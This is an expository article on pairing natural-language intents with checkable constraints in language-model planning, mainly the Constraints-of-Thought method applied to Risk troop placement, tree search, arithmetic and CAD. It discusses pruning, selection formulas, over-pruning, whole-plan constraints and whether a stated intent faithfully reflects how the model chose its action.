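# Intent-and-constraint reasoning steps in language-model planning

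## What is an intent-and-constraint step?

An intent-and-constraint step is one unit of a plan that a language model writes. The intent is a sentence in ordinary language that states the step's purpose. The constraint is a yes-or-no test that a program can run on a proposed action. A plan is a sequence of these steps, and the planner may take only actions that pass the test.

The fullest version of the idea is Constraints-of-Thought, or Const-o-T, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology. In each intent-and-constraint pair, the intent explains the plan to a person, and the constraint limits what the planner can do. *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) tests the method on the board game Risk, computer-aided design and arithmetic word problems, and a later revision adds harder mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

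### Plans written as text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the text so far. It produces a plan the same way, writing a first step and then a second that reads well after the first. Sharon, in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, calls this process "inherently myopic and prone to cascading errors", meaning that the model does not look ahead and that later steps build on early mistakes.

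Chain of thought, the best-known remedy, is free-form reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Jason Wei and colleagues introduced it as a prompting technique in 2022. It lets the model work out intermediate results, which improves its arithmetic and logic, and it gives readers something to follow. But the text doesn't constrain what the model does, so fluent reasoning can still lead to a step that can't be carried out.

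*World State Generator* (Jeong, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case of this kind. In a simulated office, an agent that has to submit an invoice for payment plans to find the invoice and then submit it. Both steps are sensible, but the payment tool rejects the second because the invoice is still a draft and needs approval first. Nothing in the instruction indicates that rule. Jeong and colleagues attribute such failures to physical limits, logical dependencies and required orders that the wording of a goal leaves out. They also report that planners relying on prompting alone often reword the rejected step and submit it again.

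Research on automated planning has an exact standard for these cases. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when the agent takes it and the final state satisfies the goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) applied this standard to four language models, including the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The models saw 50 tasks in plain language, while a hidden formal model of each task determined whether an action was allowed. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan first. When agents acted step by step, none solved more than 40%, and most of the failed runs ended with an action whose preconditions did not hold.

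How often a model breaks the rules varies widely with the model and the position. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a benchmark based on the board game Ludo, two models chose illegal moves less than 1% of the time, while the weakest did so about 40% of the time. One model chose illegal moves 4% of the time overall, but 43% of the time when the dice would carry a piece past the finishing square. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that each new GPT version made fewer illegal moves, but that every GPT model still had an illegal-move rate of at least 70% in unfamiliar positions at the lowest reasoning settings.

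Other results point the opposite way. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that the strongest models perform about as well as dedicated planning software. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), two models played a card game with a list of the legal moves in front of them. One named an illegal move 21 times in 135,319 decisions, and the other never did. A planner hardly needs written constraints to stay within the rules when a program can list the legal moves, so the case for pairing intents with constraints has to rest on more than keeping moves legal.

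### A plan for the Red continent

In Risk, players place troops on a map and then fight over its territories. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (Tambwekar, Dodeja et al., 2023) used a version with 21 territories in five continents named after colours. Each player starts with 14 troops. The researchers showed people a map on which two opponents had already placed their troops, and collected over 1,000 written strategies with the placements people chose.

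One player wanted to hold the Red continent. It would make a good base for defence, the player wrote, and would open routes of attack to most of the board, with Yellow as the next target. The player then put 7 troops on Red_B and 7 on Red_C. As intent-constraint pairs, the same plan could read:

| Step | Intent | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold Red_B in strength, so that Red is a secure base with a route into Purple. | Place 7 troops on Red_B. |
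| 2 | Hold Red_C in strength, because it opens onto Yellow, the next target, and onto Blue. | Place 7 troops on Red_C. |

In Const-o-T, the language model writes these pairs from the player's paragraph and the state of the map. A program called the checker then tests whether each proposed placement satisfies the constraint for that step. At step 2, placing seven troops on Red_C passes, but placing six there or seven on Green_A fails.

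In symbols, let *A*(*s*) be the action set, meaning all the actions open to the planner in state *s*. A constraint *c* picks out a smaller set:

*A*′(*s*) = { *a* in *A*(*s*) : *a* satisfies *c* }

Pruning means removing the other actions before the planner explores them. Const-o-T prunes within Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and focuses on the branches that score well.

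### Readable, executable, faithful

Alrashedy and colleagues use a word problem to make their case. A factory packs 12 pencils to a box and 18 boxes to a carton, produces 10 cartons, and finds 240 pencils defective. How many good pencils remain? The answer is 1,920, but a chain of thought might multiply 10 by 12, subtract 240 and arrive at minus 120. Each line is easy to read, yet the reasoning leaves out the 18 boxes per carton. The researchers made up this faulty solution, and it makes ordinary chain of thought look somewhat less reliable than it was in their own tests, where GPT-4 used it to answer 95.1% of grade-school word problems correctly. Still, the example shows that reasoning can be clearly written and wrong, with no mechanism to prevent the error.

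Alrashedy and colleagues make a good argument for using constraints. A planner can depart from its chain of thought at any point, so a person who reads and approves the reasoning may still get a different plan. The planner can't depart from a constraint in this way, because it only considers actions the constraint allows. They describe this as a change from "descriptive to prescriptive" reasoning. On this view, a user could read a short list of purposes before anything happens, correct the one that looks wrong, and rely on the program to follow the correction.

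That argument runs together three properties which can come apart:

- A step is **readable** if a person can follow it.
- A step is **executable** if a program can act on it without further interpretation.
- A step is **faithful** if the reason it gives is the reason that in fact produced the action.

In an intent-and-constraint pair, the intent is a plain sentence, and the constraint is executable in the sense that a program can test it, as with "Place 7 troops on Red_B." Alrashedy and colleagues also call a whole plan executable when the environment will accept it. A constraint can be executable in the first sense and still demand something impossible. On one of the maps that Tambwekar and colleagues used, an opponent already holds Red_B. A program could still read the instruction to place 7 troops there, but the move would be illegal. The first sense also weakens outside games, because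 Const-o-T uses a second language model to score the steps for design code and arithmetic.

Faithfulness is only implied. The inference has some support, because the constraint does restrict the action, and the model writes the intent first, which may well shape the constraint. But the checker reads only the constraint. Suppose the second intent in the table were "Hold Red_C to block an attack from Yellow." That sounds just as reasonable, but it is false on this map, because the connection between Red_C and Yellow runs only out of Red, and the only entrance to Red from another continent is through Red_A. The seven troops would still pass the check.

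A true reason would not show that the step is faithful to how the model chose its action. The model could choose a placement on other grounds and attach a correct justification afterwards. A false reason can also be faithful, if the model misread the map and placed the troops because of that mistake. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues make the general point that a persuasive rationale need not reflect the computation behind an answer, so they score only the actions.

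Two other results show that a model's reasoning or internal state can differ from its output. One of the card players in *Alpha-Kitten* discussed the odds in the deck well but did not apply the relevant rule when it mattered. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found that models may distinguish valid from invalid actions internally even when their output probabilities do not. Neither result concerns intent-constraint pairs, but they make it unsafe to assume that the sentence beside an action describes what produced it. Testing this requires changing the sentence and checking whether the plan changes too.

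### Domain rules and strategy constraints

Alrashedy and colleagues describe the constraint as "pruning actions that violate domain rules". A domain rule is part of the task itself. In the opening phase of Risk, for example, a player may place troops only on empty territories. But "Place 7 troops on Red_B" expresses what one player wanted rather than a rule of Risk, and most of the actions it prunes are legal.

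On the map just mentioned, the two opponents occupy ten of the 21 territories. The first step of a plan names a territory and a number of troops from 1 to 14, which gives 294 combinations. The rule about empty territories removes 140 of them. The human player on that map put 7 troops on Purple_E, and a constraint requiring this removes 153 of the 154 legal moves that remain.

All the constraints that Tambwekar and colleagues collected are of this strategic kind. Participants chose from nine templates, among them "I must have troops on (continent)" and "I must have troops on at most (number) continents". A player who breaks either of these has abandoned a strategy but has not cheated. The templates are also much looser than a fixed placement. For example, "I must have troops on Purple" doesn't specify which Purple territories to use or how many troops to put on each.

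Robotics research distinguishes intent from constraints more carefully. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of the instruction "wash the cup". Mixing incompatible cleaning agents would violate a rule, and putting the cup out of reach would make the task physically infeasible. If there are several cups, it may be unclear which one the user means. The survey also describes RoboGuard, a safety system for robots that plan with language models. When a plan conflicts with a safety rule, RoboGuard enforces the rule and departs from the user's preferences as little as possible.

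Const-o-T filters candidate actions both for legality and for agreement with the constraint. Describing the two filters as one is a problem because their errors look different. If the legality check fails, the game or the payment tool will usually reject the move, and someone will notice. But if the model has misunderstood the strategy, the constraint discards good legal moves and the game continues without an error.

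The distinction is less clear in arithmetic. A constraint such as *pencils* = 10 × 18 × 12 restates the facts of the question rather than expressing a preference or a standing rule, and an error in it simply leads to a wrong answer.

### Where the idea came from

The vocabulary is military. In *ADP 6-0* (2019), its manual on command, the US Army defines commander's intent as "a clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the end state the commander wants. It may also list key tasks, such as terrain the force must control. The statement should be no longer than a brief paragraph, so that soldiers two levels down can remember and act on it when the operation departs from the plan. The manual's example of command through shared understanding is a letter Ulysses Grant sent William Sherman in April 1864. Grant told Sherman to break up Johnston's army and push into the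 enemy's interior, but left him free to do so "in your own way".

Pradyumna Tambwekar and colleagues represented a commander's intent as a set of goals, which a player rates from −100 to 100, and a set of constraints, which any solution has to meet. They wanted people to be able to describe a strategy in everyday language and have a machine follow it without constant guidance. Tambwekar and Matthew Gombolay, another researcher on that project, later worked on Const-o-T, which combines the idea with chain-of-thought prompting. In Const-o-T, the model reasons in steps, each with its own intent and constraint.

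Const-o-T differs from Army doctrine in two ways. The doctrine tells commanders to state the result and leave the method to subordinates, whereas "Place 7 troops on Red_B" specifies the method exactly. The manual also expects commanders to prepare their own intent, but in Const-o-T the model writes the intent for every step, based on what the user has said. The player who wanted Red wrote a long paragraph about it without mentioning Red_B or Red_C, so the model supplied any purpose given for those two placements.

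## How does a constraint narrow the planner's choices?

Const-o-T extracts the intent-constraint pairs before it searches for actions. Tighter constraints leave less to decide during the search. If a constraint names both a territory and a number of troops, the model has in effect chosen the move before the search starts.

### From a paragraph to a list of pairs

The model receives the player's strategy, the map and a prompt that explains the rules of Risk and lists which territories connect. Under the prompt's instructions, the model must place all the troops this turn, use only unoccupied territories and name no territory twice. It answers in a fixed format with four fields for each step: the step's number, an intent, a constraint and a placement. In the prompt's example, the intent is to protect the continent's border by reinforcing Green_C, and the constraint is "Place 5 troops on Green_C".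 The placement repeats the territory and number of troops as a complete move that the game can read.

A program then tests each pair. All the fields must be present, the intent must be of a reasonable length, and the constraint must fit a set grammar. The constraint should also be feasible, meaning that the action it specifies is legal and within the player's resources, although Alrashedy and colleagues' procedure applies this test only "if available". The program drops any pair that fails and does not prompt the model for a replacement, so a step with a formatting error is lost along with its part of the strategy.

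The program goes through the pairs one at a time. Suppose one pair puts 8 troops on Red_B and another puts 8 on Red_C. Each is possible alone, but together they need 16 troops and the player has only 14. Detecting the conflict would require a running total, and the procedure as described does not include one.

### The constraint as a function

In the revised version of the method, a constraint is a function κ (kappa) that takes a proposed action *a* and returns 1 if the action satisfies the constraint and 0 otherwise. The reduced action set, now written *A*κ(*s*), contains the actions for which κ(*a*) = 1.

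In Risk this is easy to compute, because the program only has to compare a territory and a number. It is harder in other domains, such as computer-aided design, where a constraint is an English sentence about, say, the radius and position of a hole, and the proposed action is a piece of code. The language model that judges such steps grades them from 0 to 1, so a yes-or-no answer requires a cut-off.

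The function κ takes only the action as input, so "Place 7 troops on Red_B" gives the same answer on every map, and a separate legality test must check whether Red_B is empty. Some ordinary strategies do not fit this form. For example, whether a placement helps to "spread over three continents" depends on where the earlier troops went. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar, 2026) defines its checker over both the state and the action, which allows conditions like this. Const-o-T can account for such conditions only later, when it scores the position.

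How much a constraint narrows the planner's choices depends on how exact it is. For example, a planner might have 14 identical troops to place on a board with 10 open territories. If territories can be left empty, there are 817,190 ways to divide the troops (23 choose 9). The table shows how many of these allocations remain under different constraints.

| What the constraints require | Allocations left |
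|---|---|
| Nothing | 817,190 |
| At least one troop on Purple, which has 3 of the 10 open territories | 778,430 |
| Exactly 7 troops on Red_B | 6,435 |
| Troops on Red_B and Red_C only | 15 |
| Exactly 7 troops on Red_B and 7 on Red_C | 1 |

The constraint about Purple, which is worded like one of the templates that Tambwekar and colleagues gave their players, rules out less than 5% of the allocations. The two exact placements rule out all but one, which is the plan the model has already written in the placement fields, so the constraints then only restate the action.

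Constraints in Risk are usually exact. The prompt's sample constraints all name a territory and a number of troops, whether for placing troops, attacking, or moving troops between territories. Most of the narrowing from 817,190 options to 1 therefore happens when the model extracts these pairs of territories and troop numbers, and the accuracy of that extraction limits the quality of the player's plan.

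### Growing the tree

Monte Carlo tree search represents states as nodes and actions as the branches between them. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026), which uses the technique to find flaws in planning problems, gives the usual cycle of four steps. Const-o-T adapts them as follows:

1. **Selection.** The search starts at the root, which is the current map, and follows the most promising branch at each node until it reaches a node with no children.
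2. **Expansion.** The language model reads the state, the active constraint and the player's strategy, and proposes several next actions. A program keeps those that are legal and satisfy the constraint, and adds them to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** A scoring function rates the result.
4. **Backup.** The search passes the score back up the path to the root, where it informs later rounds.

In Risk, the score is a weighted sum of six goals minus a penalty for violations. One goal measures how many of the open territories next to an enemy the player has occupied, and another measures how close together the troops are. There are nine kinds of violation, such as leaving a continent's border undefended, and the penalty is large enough that one violation can outweigh all the goals.

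Alrashedy and colleagues also add 1 to the reward of any action that satisfies its constraint. Every action that passes the filter gets this bonus, so the bonus doesn't distinguish between the remaining candidates. The planner's choice among them depends on the score and the selection formula.

### The selection formula

At each node, the search picks the action *a* with the highest total:

*Q*(*v*,*a*) + *c* √[ ln(1 + *N*(*v*)) / (1 + *N*(*v*,*a*)) ] + λ ln *P*(*a*)

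*Q*(*v*,*a*) is the average value the search has found so far for taking action *a* at node *v*. The middle term is an exploration bonus, weighted by *c*. *N*(*v*) is the number of visits to the node and *N*(*v*,*a*) is the number of times the search has tried that action there, so the bonus is larger for actions it has rarely tried. The first two terms make up a standard rule called UCT.

Const-o-T adds the last term. *P*(*a*) is the probability that the language model assigns to the action, given the state and the constraint, and λ sets the term's weight. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the term works as a penalty that grows as the probability falls.

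Suppose the search has visited a node three times and two permitted actions lead out of it. Let *c* be 1.4, close to the √2 that *Planning Task Shielding* gives as typical when values lie between 0 and 1, and let λ be 0.1.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Visits | 1 | 2 |
| Exploration bonus | 1.17 | 0.95 |
| Total without the last term | 1.77 | **1.85** |
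| Model's probability | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| λ times its logarithm | −0.07 | −0.30 |
| Total with the last term | **1.70** | 1.55 |

Action 2 has the better record and scores higher on the first two terms. Adding the third term puts action 1 ahead, because the model assigns it ten times the probability. Both actions satisfy the constraint. Someone reading the plan would see a purpose and a condition, but couldn't tell from them why the search passed over action 2, which has an average value of 0.9.

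There are decent reasons to let the model's probabilities influence the search. *Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2023) used next-token probabilities to guide a tree search over programs, on the grounds that the space of programs is too large for tree search alone. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* treats the probabilities as a useful guide when the search can make only a few calls to the model. Const-o-T runs very few rounds of search, so it has little other information to guide it.

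However, the probabilities can depend on wording that doesn't affect strategy. *Scattered Forest Search* (2024), another method for searching over programs, derives a direction's probability from the cumulative probabilities of its tokens, so "Place 7 troops on Red_B" and "Put seven troops in Red_B" would get different probabilities although they are the same move.

Const-o-T also gives the model's opinion a more lasting influence than the best-known rule of this type. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, sets out PUCT, the rule in the game-playing program AlphaZero. PUCT multiplies the exploration bonus by the prior probability:

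*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of times the search has tried *a*

As *n* grows, the whole bonus shrinks, including the prior's effect. With *c* at 1.4 and 100 visits to each action, the gap between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05 makes a difference of about 0.09 to the score. In the Const-o-T formula, the same gap makes a difference of 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23, after any number of visits. At equal visit counts, the less likely action therefore needs a value more than 0.23 higher to get the better score.

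It is unclear how far this applies to the published results, because the first version of the paper gives the formula above in its text but a different rule in its pseudocode. The pseudocode leaves out the model's probability and adds *c* as a constant to every action, which doesn't change how they rank. If the program followed the pseudocode, the model's preferences determined which actions it proposed but had no direct effect on which one was selected.

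### Candidates first, filter second

In practice, the language model proposes a few actions and the program removes the ones the constraint forbids, although the definition of *A*κ(*s*) suggests that the planner starts with every legal action.

The difference matters most when a constraint is loose. If three Purple territories are open, "place troops on Purple" permits 42 single placements, from 1 to 14 troops on each. If the model proposes five actions and three of them are on Purple, the search considers only those three. The other 39 placements also satisfy the constraint, but they never enter the tree. In this design, a constraint can only remove actions from the model's proposals, so a good move that the model did not propose stays out of the plan.

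A planner can apply the rules earlier, while the language model is writing, as Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) do for simulated household tasks in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*. A formal model of the household lists what must be true before each action and what changes afterwards. At every token, the planner works out which continuations could still end in an action that is possible in the current state, and sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. If the fridge is closed, the language model cannot finish writing an instruction that needs it open. No candidate fails the test, so the planner doesn't generate tokens for candidates it would then reject.

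Albinhassan and colleagues also measured how much the rules and the tree search each contribute. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks with plans of up to 30 actions, their largest model succeeded 15.4% of the time with neither, 32.3% with the rules alone, 29.2% with tree search alone and 95.5% with both. On VirtualHome, where plans had at most eight actions, either one alone was enough to reach about 99%.

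Those results support combining search with constraints that exclude impossible actions. The household rules in ALFWorld leave many possible actions, so the search still has to find a sequence that reaches the goal. In Risk, Const-o-T's constraints usually fix the move, as when they specify an exact troop placement, and the search then has nothing left to choose. The ALFWorld figures are therefore weak evidence of how much search adds to Const-o-T in Risk.

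Const-o-T also needs a rule for when none of the model's candidates passes. In the first version, the program falls back on the full set of legal actions and takes any that satisfy the constraint. This works in Risk because a program can list every placement. For example, if the model proposes six troops on Red_C, five on Red_C and seven on Green_A, the fallback will still find seven on Red_C. It could not work the same way for design code, because nobody can list all the code a model might write.

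The revised version falls back only on candidates that the model has already sampled. By then, each of them has failed the legality test, the constraint, or both, so the search can continue only with an action that the filter was meant to exclude.

An ablation (a comparison with one component changed) in the first version describes another approach, "hard" enforcement, in which the program rejects an output that breaks the constraint and has the model try again until one passes. The published search procedure has no such loop.

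### One round for each constraint

Most tree searches repeat their cycle many times. Astorga and colleagues, for instance, ran 16 rounds and generated 20 candidates at each expansion. Const-o-T runs one round for each constraint, and that constraint guides the round.

For the player who wanted the Red continent, the search takes two rounds. In the first, the active constraint is "Place 7 troops on Red_B." The model proposes several placements, but only one passes, so the tree gains a single branch. In the second, the search follows that branch and applies "Place 7 troops on Red_C", and again only one placement passes. The tree is now a straight line, so the selection formula has never had two actions to compare, and the search returns the two placements that the model wrote during extraction.

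With looser constraints the tree does branch, but the visit counts stay very low. Weichart notes that the standard rule converges on the best choice as visits increase. Two or five rounds are far too few for that to apply. New branches from the same node start with the same visit count, so their exploration bonuses are equal, and the choice between them depends on one score each and the model's own preference. Even the worked example above needs a plan with at least four constraints, because the search must have visited the node three times before it chooses.

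Alrashedy and colleagues explain the design as a way to make search effort "scale with strategy complexity". The number of constraints is a rough measure of that complexity. A detailed strategy that fixes five placements gets five rounds even though little remains to decide, while a vague one that yields a single loose constraint gets one round despite leaving hundreds of thousands of allocations open. In arithmetic, the prompt limits a solution to seven steps and therefore the search to seven rounds.

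In an ablation on 150 Risk examples, capping the depth of the search tree at the number of constraints gave more accurate placements than letting it grow freely, so deeper searches are not necessarily better here. This is consistent with the extracted pairs providing most of the information. Still, scores with and without the search differ slightly, so the full procedure must change at least some plans.

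### How much the constraints prune

Alrashedy and colleagues measured the branching factor, the average number of actions open at each step of the search. With GPT-4 on Risk, it started above 140 and gradually fell with every method. Const-o-T reduced it by more than 20 over the first six steps compared with both plain tree search and tree search guided by chain of thought. With a LLaMA model, the reduction was more than 25 between steps three and five.

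A drop of 20 from 140 is about one seventh, much less than the definition of a constraint suggests. With 14 troops and 10 open territories there are exactly 140 single placements, so the starting figure is about the size of the whole set of legal moves. An exact constraint would cut it to 1. Either the constraints in these runs were often much looser than the prompt's examples, or the figure counts something other than the actions left after filtering. The revised version describes the reduced set as far smaller than the full one, but the measured drop does not support that.

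Astorga and colleagues provide better evidence that pruning can concentrate a search. They gave a small Llama model four kinds of optimisation problem, including packing items under a weight limit and assigning people to roles. Like Const-o-T, their program removes infeasible actions after the model proposes them. It also merges proposals that express the same action in different words.

With both the feasibility check and duplicate merging on, 72.8% of the final answers from tree search were feasible. Without the check, the share fell to 16.4% and the effective branching factor rose from 15.04 to 25.70. This factor is calculated from how often a search with a fixed budget reaches a solution close to the best one, not by counting branches, and a lower number means that more of the effort ends in good solutions. With the check off, merging duplicates made almost no difference to tree search.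 In beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each stage, the factor rose from 13.04 to 53.07 without the check and to 82.88 without either feature.

The feasibility check in those experiments never removes a good solution by mistake, because it enforces the true limits of the problem, such as the weight a bag can hold. The gains from that check do not fully carry over to a strategy constraint that a model has extracted from a player's paragraph, since such a constraint can wrongly rule out good solutions.

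Other tree searches limit branching without using the player's strategy. *Planning Task Shielding* describes progressive widening, which adds children to a node only as its visits increase, for example in proportion to the square root of the visit count. This reduces computation on a large board but does not distinguish moves that suit the player's plan from those that do not. Constraints can make that distinction if the model has extracted them correctly.

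### The final check

When the search ends, Const-o-T compares the finished plan with the list of constraints and deletes any action that no constraint supports. It does not repair the plan or search again for a substitute.

The final check can delete an action that the fallback let in, leaving the plan unfinished. Suppose that in the second round for the Red continent the model proposes only two moves, placing 6 troops on Red_C or placing 7 on Green_A. Both are legal, but neither satisfies "Place 7 troops on Red_C." If the fallback lets one of them into the tree, the final check will delete it because no constraint supports it. Every action left in the plan then matches a constraint, but the player has 7 troops on Red_B and 7 still in hand, in a phase that requires placing all 14.

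## What does passing the check guarantee?

If the checker is correct and the planner never uses its fallback, every action in a Const-o-T plan satisfies the constraint for its step. For a plan with actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and constraints κ₁, …, κₙ:

κᵢ(*a*ᵢ) = 1 for every *i* from 1 to *n*

Every action in the plan has passed the check, because only actions that pass enter the search tree and the plan is a path through that tree. In Risk, each action was also legal when the planner chose it.

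An incomplete plan can meet the guarantee. A plan with no actions meets it trivially, and so does one that carries out only two of a player's five constraints. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the constraints express what the player wanted.

### Rules about the whole plan

A plan can break a rule even if each of its steps passes the check. Suppose a variant of Risk let players hold troops back, and a player with 14 troops wanted to keep 4 in reserve, leaving 10 to place. If the constraint on each step is "Place at most 10 troops", three placements of 4 all pass, but together they use 12.

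There are 1,000 ways to put between 1 and 10 troops on each of three territories. All pass the step-by-step check, but only 120 use 10 troops or fewer in total. Dividing the limit in advance, with at most 3 troops per territory, would protect the reserve but allow only 27 of those 120.

In *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026) tested a travel assistant that combines an itinerary planner, a budget planner and a packing program. Each program keeps to its own limits, but the attractions, flights and hotel are all paid for from the same budget. Among requests that had a budget and a feasible plan, running the programs in sequence broke a shared limit 20.7% of the time. Giving each program its own safety margin was too cautious, producing a plan for 30% of requests, compared with 60% for a single margin on the total cost.

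Language models planning alone have similar trouble. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on planning trips with limits on total time and money. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, scored 88.5% on practical feasibility and met all of the user's personal requirements in 83.3% of tasks. Only 35% of its plans were fully correct, because a single overspend or timetable clash makes the whole plan wrong.

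One remedy is to give the checker the state as well as the action. It can then add the proposed troops to those already on the board and check that the total is at most 10. The first two placements of 4 pass, but the third fails because there is room for only 2 more troops.

*HiMAP-Travel* (2026) offers some support for tracking a shared state. On five-day trips, a planner that worked through the days in order stayed within budget 98% of the time on day one but only 42% on day five. A system that kept a shared record of spending did so 91% of the time on day five. It also planned each day in a separate context, which kept the model's working text short, so the shared record may explain only part of the gain.

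Const-o-T's scoring penalties, such as the one for occupying too few continents, cover the whole board, but they only worsen a position's score. If one candidate passes the filter, the search takes it whatever its score. None of the nine penalties limits the total number of troops. Each penalty is either on or off, so a plan incurs the same penalty for a requirement it has not yet met as for a rule it has broken. For example, every plan has troops on fewer than three continents after the first placement.

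### Rules about sequences

Linear temporal logic can separate "broken" from "not yet met". It is a formal language for rules about the order of events, built from statements that are true or false at each step and operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use it to monitor language-model agents. One of their examples is that a company that receives a valid invoice must eventually pay it:

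always (invoice received → eventually paid)

After each event, the program rewrites the rule as whatever the agent still has to do. The rule stays the same until an invoice arrives. The program then adds "eventually paid", and removes it when the payment goes through. At any point, the verdict on a rule is "satisfied", "violated" or "not violated or satisfied yet". An unpaid invoice gets the third verdict because the agent can still pay.

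The logic does not do arithmetic, so to protect the reserve, another program would have to count the troops and supply the statement "more than 10 troops are on the board". The rule could then require that statement to be false at every step.

### Dead ends

Even a checker that has access to the state can approve a first step that makes the goal impossible to reach. Suppose the player with 10 troops to place wants to hold three territories with at least 3 troops on each. A first placement of 5 passes, since it is large enough and within the limit. But the other two territories need 6 troops between them, and only 5 remain.

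Temporal logic does not prevent this. An undecided verdict means that some sequence of events would satisfy the rule, but the game may not allow any such sequence.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that applies rules about sequences of actions to customer-service agents, such as confirming a customer's identity before opening an order. A solver tests each proposed action together with everything the agent has done so far. If the agent runs out of attempts without finding a permitted action, Agent-C records an error instead of acting. If the agent tries to finish before completing a required action, such as closing a file it opened, Agent-C ends the session with an error.

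With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed within the rules rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. It still failed almost three in ten tasks without breaking any rules.

A stricter check would allow an action only if the plan could still be finished afterwards. Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo (2026), in *SEM-CTRL*, apply this idea to each token that a language model writes. If *y* is the text so far, the permitted next tokens are:

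*C*(*y*) = { *t* : some complete, valid output begins with *y* followed by *t* }

The same test would reject placing 5 troops at the start and allow 3 or 4. It is slow because it has to account for everything that could follow, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially. On Blocksworld, a standard planning task about stacking blocks, the checks averaged 36 seconds per problem with a large Llama model.

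### Over-pruning

Over-pruning occurs when a constraint removes an action that a good plan needs. The removed action never enters the tree, and the search estimates values and applies its exploration bonus only for actions in the tree, so it can't recover the action however many rounds it runs.

Pruning the set of legal plans can never raise the best available score, and it lowers that score unless at least one of the best plans satisfies every constraint.

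Alrashedy and colleagues list over-pruning among Const-o-T's main failures in Risk. One player called Yellow a "get away" from which to reach any other continent. The player put 3 troops on Yellow_D and spread the other 11 over four territories in Green, Blue and Purple. Const-o-T put all 14 on Yellow_D. A constraint that fixes 14 troops there rules out every placement in the player's plan, including the 3 troops on Yellow_D.

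Rules that every solution must obey can't cause over-pruning. SEM-CTRL uses rules like this, such as the Blocksworld rule that the robot's hand must be empty before it picks up a block. Albinhassan and colleagues deliberately leave each problem's goal out of the rules, so that one set of rules works for every Blocksworld problem, and use tree search to find a plan that reaches the goal. They also warn that considering only the model's few most likely suggestions, the usual way to keep a search small, can discard the solution.

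Loose rules allow useless plans. For example, a plan that repeatedly picks up a block and puts it down again is valid. On 50 Blocksworld problems, a small Llama model restricted by the rules wrote a valid plan every time but solved only 6%. Adding tree search raised this to 76%, and raised a much larger Llama model from 40% to 98%.

A model can also score highly without having validity enforced. On the full set of 600 problems, the larger model with SEM-CTRL solved 96.8%. OpenAI's o4-mini, an older reasoning model, solved 98.5% with no rules imposed on it, and the difference was not statistically significant. SEM-CTRL's advantage there was that it guaranteed no plan would contain an illegal move.

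Const-o-T's exact constraints in Risk rule out most useless plans, but the search can't correct a wrong constraint.

### Deleted steps

When Const-o-T's final check deletes an action in the opening phase of Risk, the damage is limited, because one placement rarely depends on another.

In other tasks, later steps build on earlier ones. The example in Const-o-T's design prompt creates a base plate, then drills a hole through its centre. If the final check deleted the plate, there would be nothing to drill. Const-o-T's arithmetic example calculates the white fibre needed for a robe, then adds the blue. Without the first step, the sum would contain an undefined quantity.

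Deleting a step can therefore invalidate a check that a later action has already passed. The action still satisfies its constraint, because κ takes only the action as input. But it may no longer be legal, because the planner tested its legality in a state that the deleted step helped create.

Alrashedy and colleagues prefer a partial plan to an infeasible one because they treat the final check as a safeguard against violated constraints. This preference makes sense for troop placements, since the player can see what is missing and place the rest. It makes less sense for a design or a calculation, where a missing step can make the others worthless.

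The final check has little effect on scores in Risk. Alrashedy and colleagues compared plans with players' own placements using earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one arrangement of troops into the other. On 200 examples, turning off the check raised the distance from 0.51 to 0.53.

Applying the constraints during the search, instead of after the model had generated its candidates, made a larger difference. On 100 examples, it reduced the distance from 0.86 to 0.75 and the average time from 13.6 to 9.8 seconds. Filtering afterward often failed because an early violation had already spoiled the plan.

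*SymPlanner* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) repairs invalid actions instead of deleting them. A language model proposes an action, and a program that simulates the task tries to carry it out. If the action is impossible, the program reports the problem and the model revises its proposal. The next step starts from the state that the corrected action produced, so the plan has no gap.

On 120 Blocksworld problems, GPT-4.1 solved 54.2% with SymPlanner and 20.8% with the correction step removed. Correction also gives the model more attempts, which may account for part of the gain. Nearly half of the problems remained unsolved even with correction, so a simulator that reliably catches impossible actions does not ensure that the model finds the right ones.

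### When the checker is a language model

The guarantee depends on the checker being correct. In Risk, the checker is a set of Python rules. Anyone can read the code, and it gives the same answer every time.

For design and arithmetic, the validators are language models. A program could measure a hole in the finished object and compare its radius with the required one, but it would need the constraint in machine-readable form, and Const-o-T's design prompt specifies a "plain-English geometric constraint".

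The prompt for scoring design code is even looser. It includes a description of the whole object and the code for one step, but not the constraint, and the judging model rates how useful the code is. A high score therefore means that the code looks helpful for building the object, but it doesn't show that the hole has the right radius.

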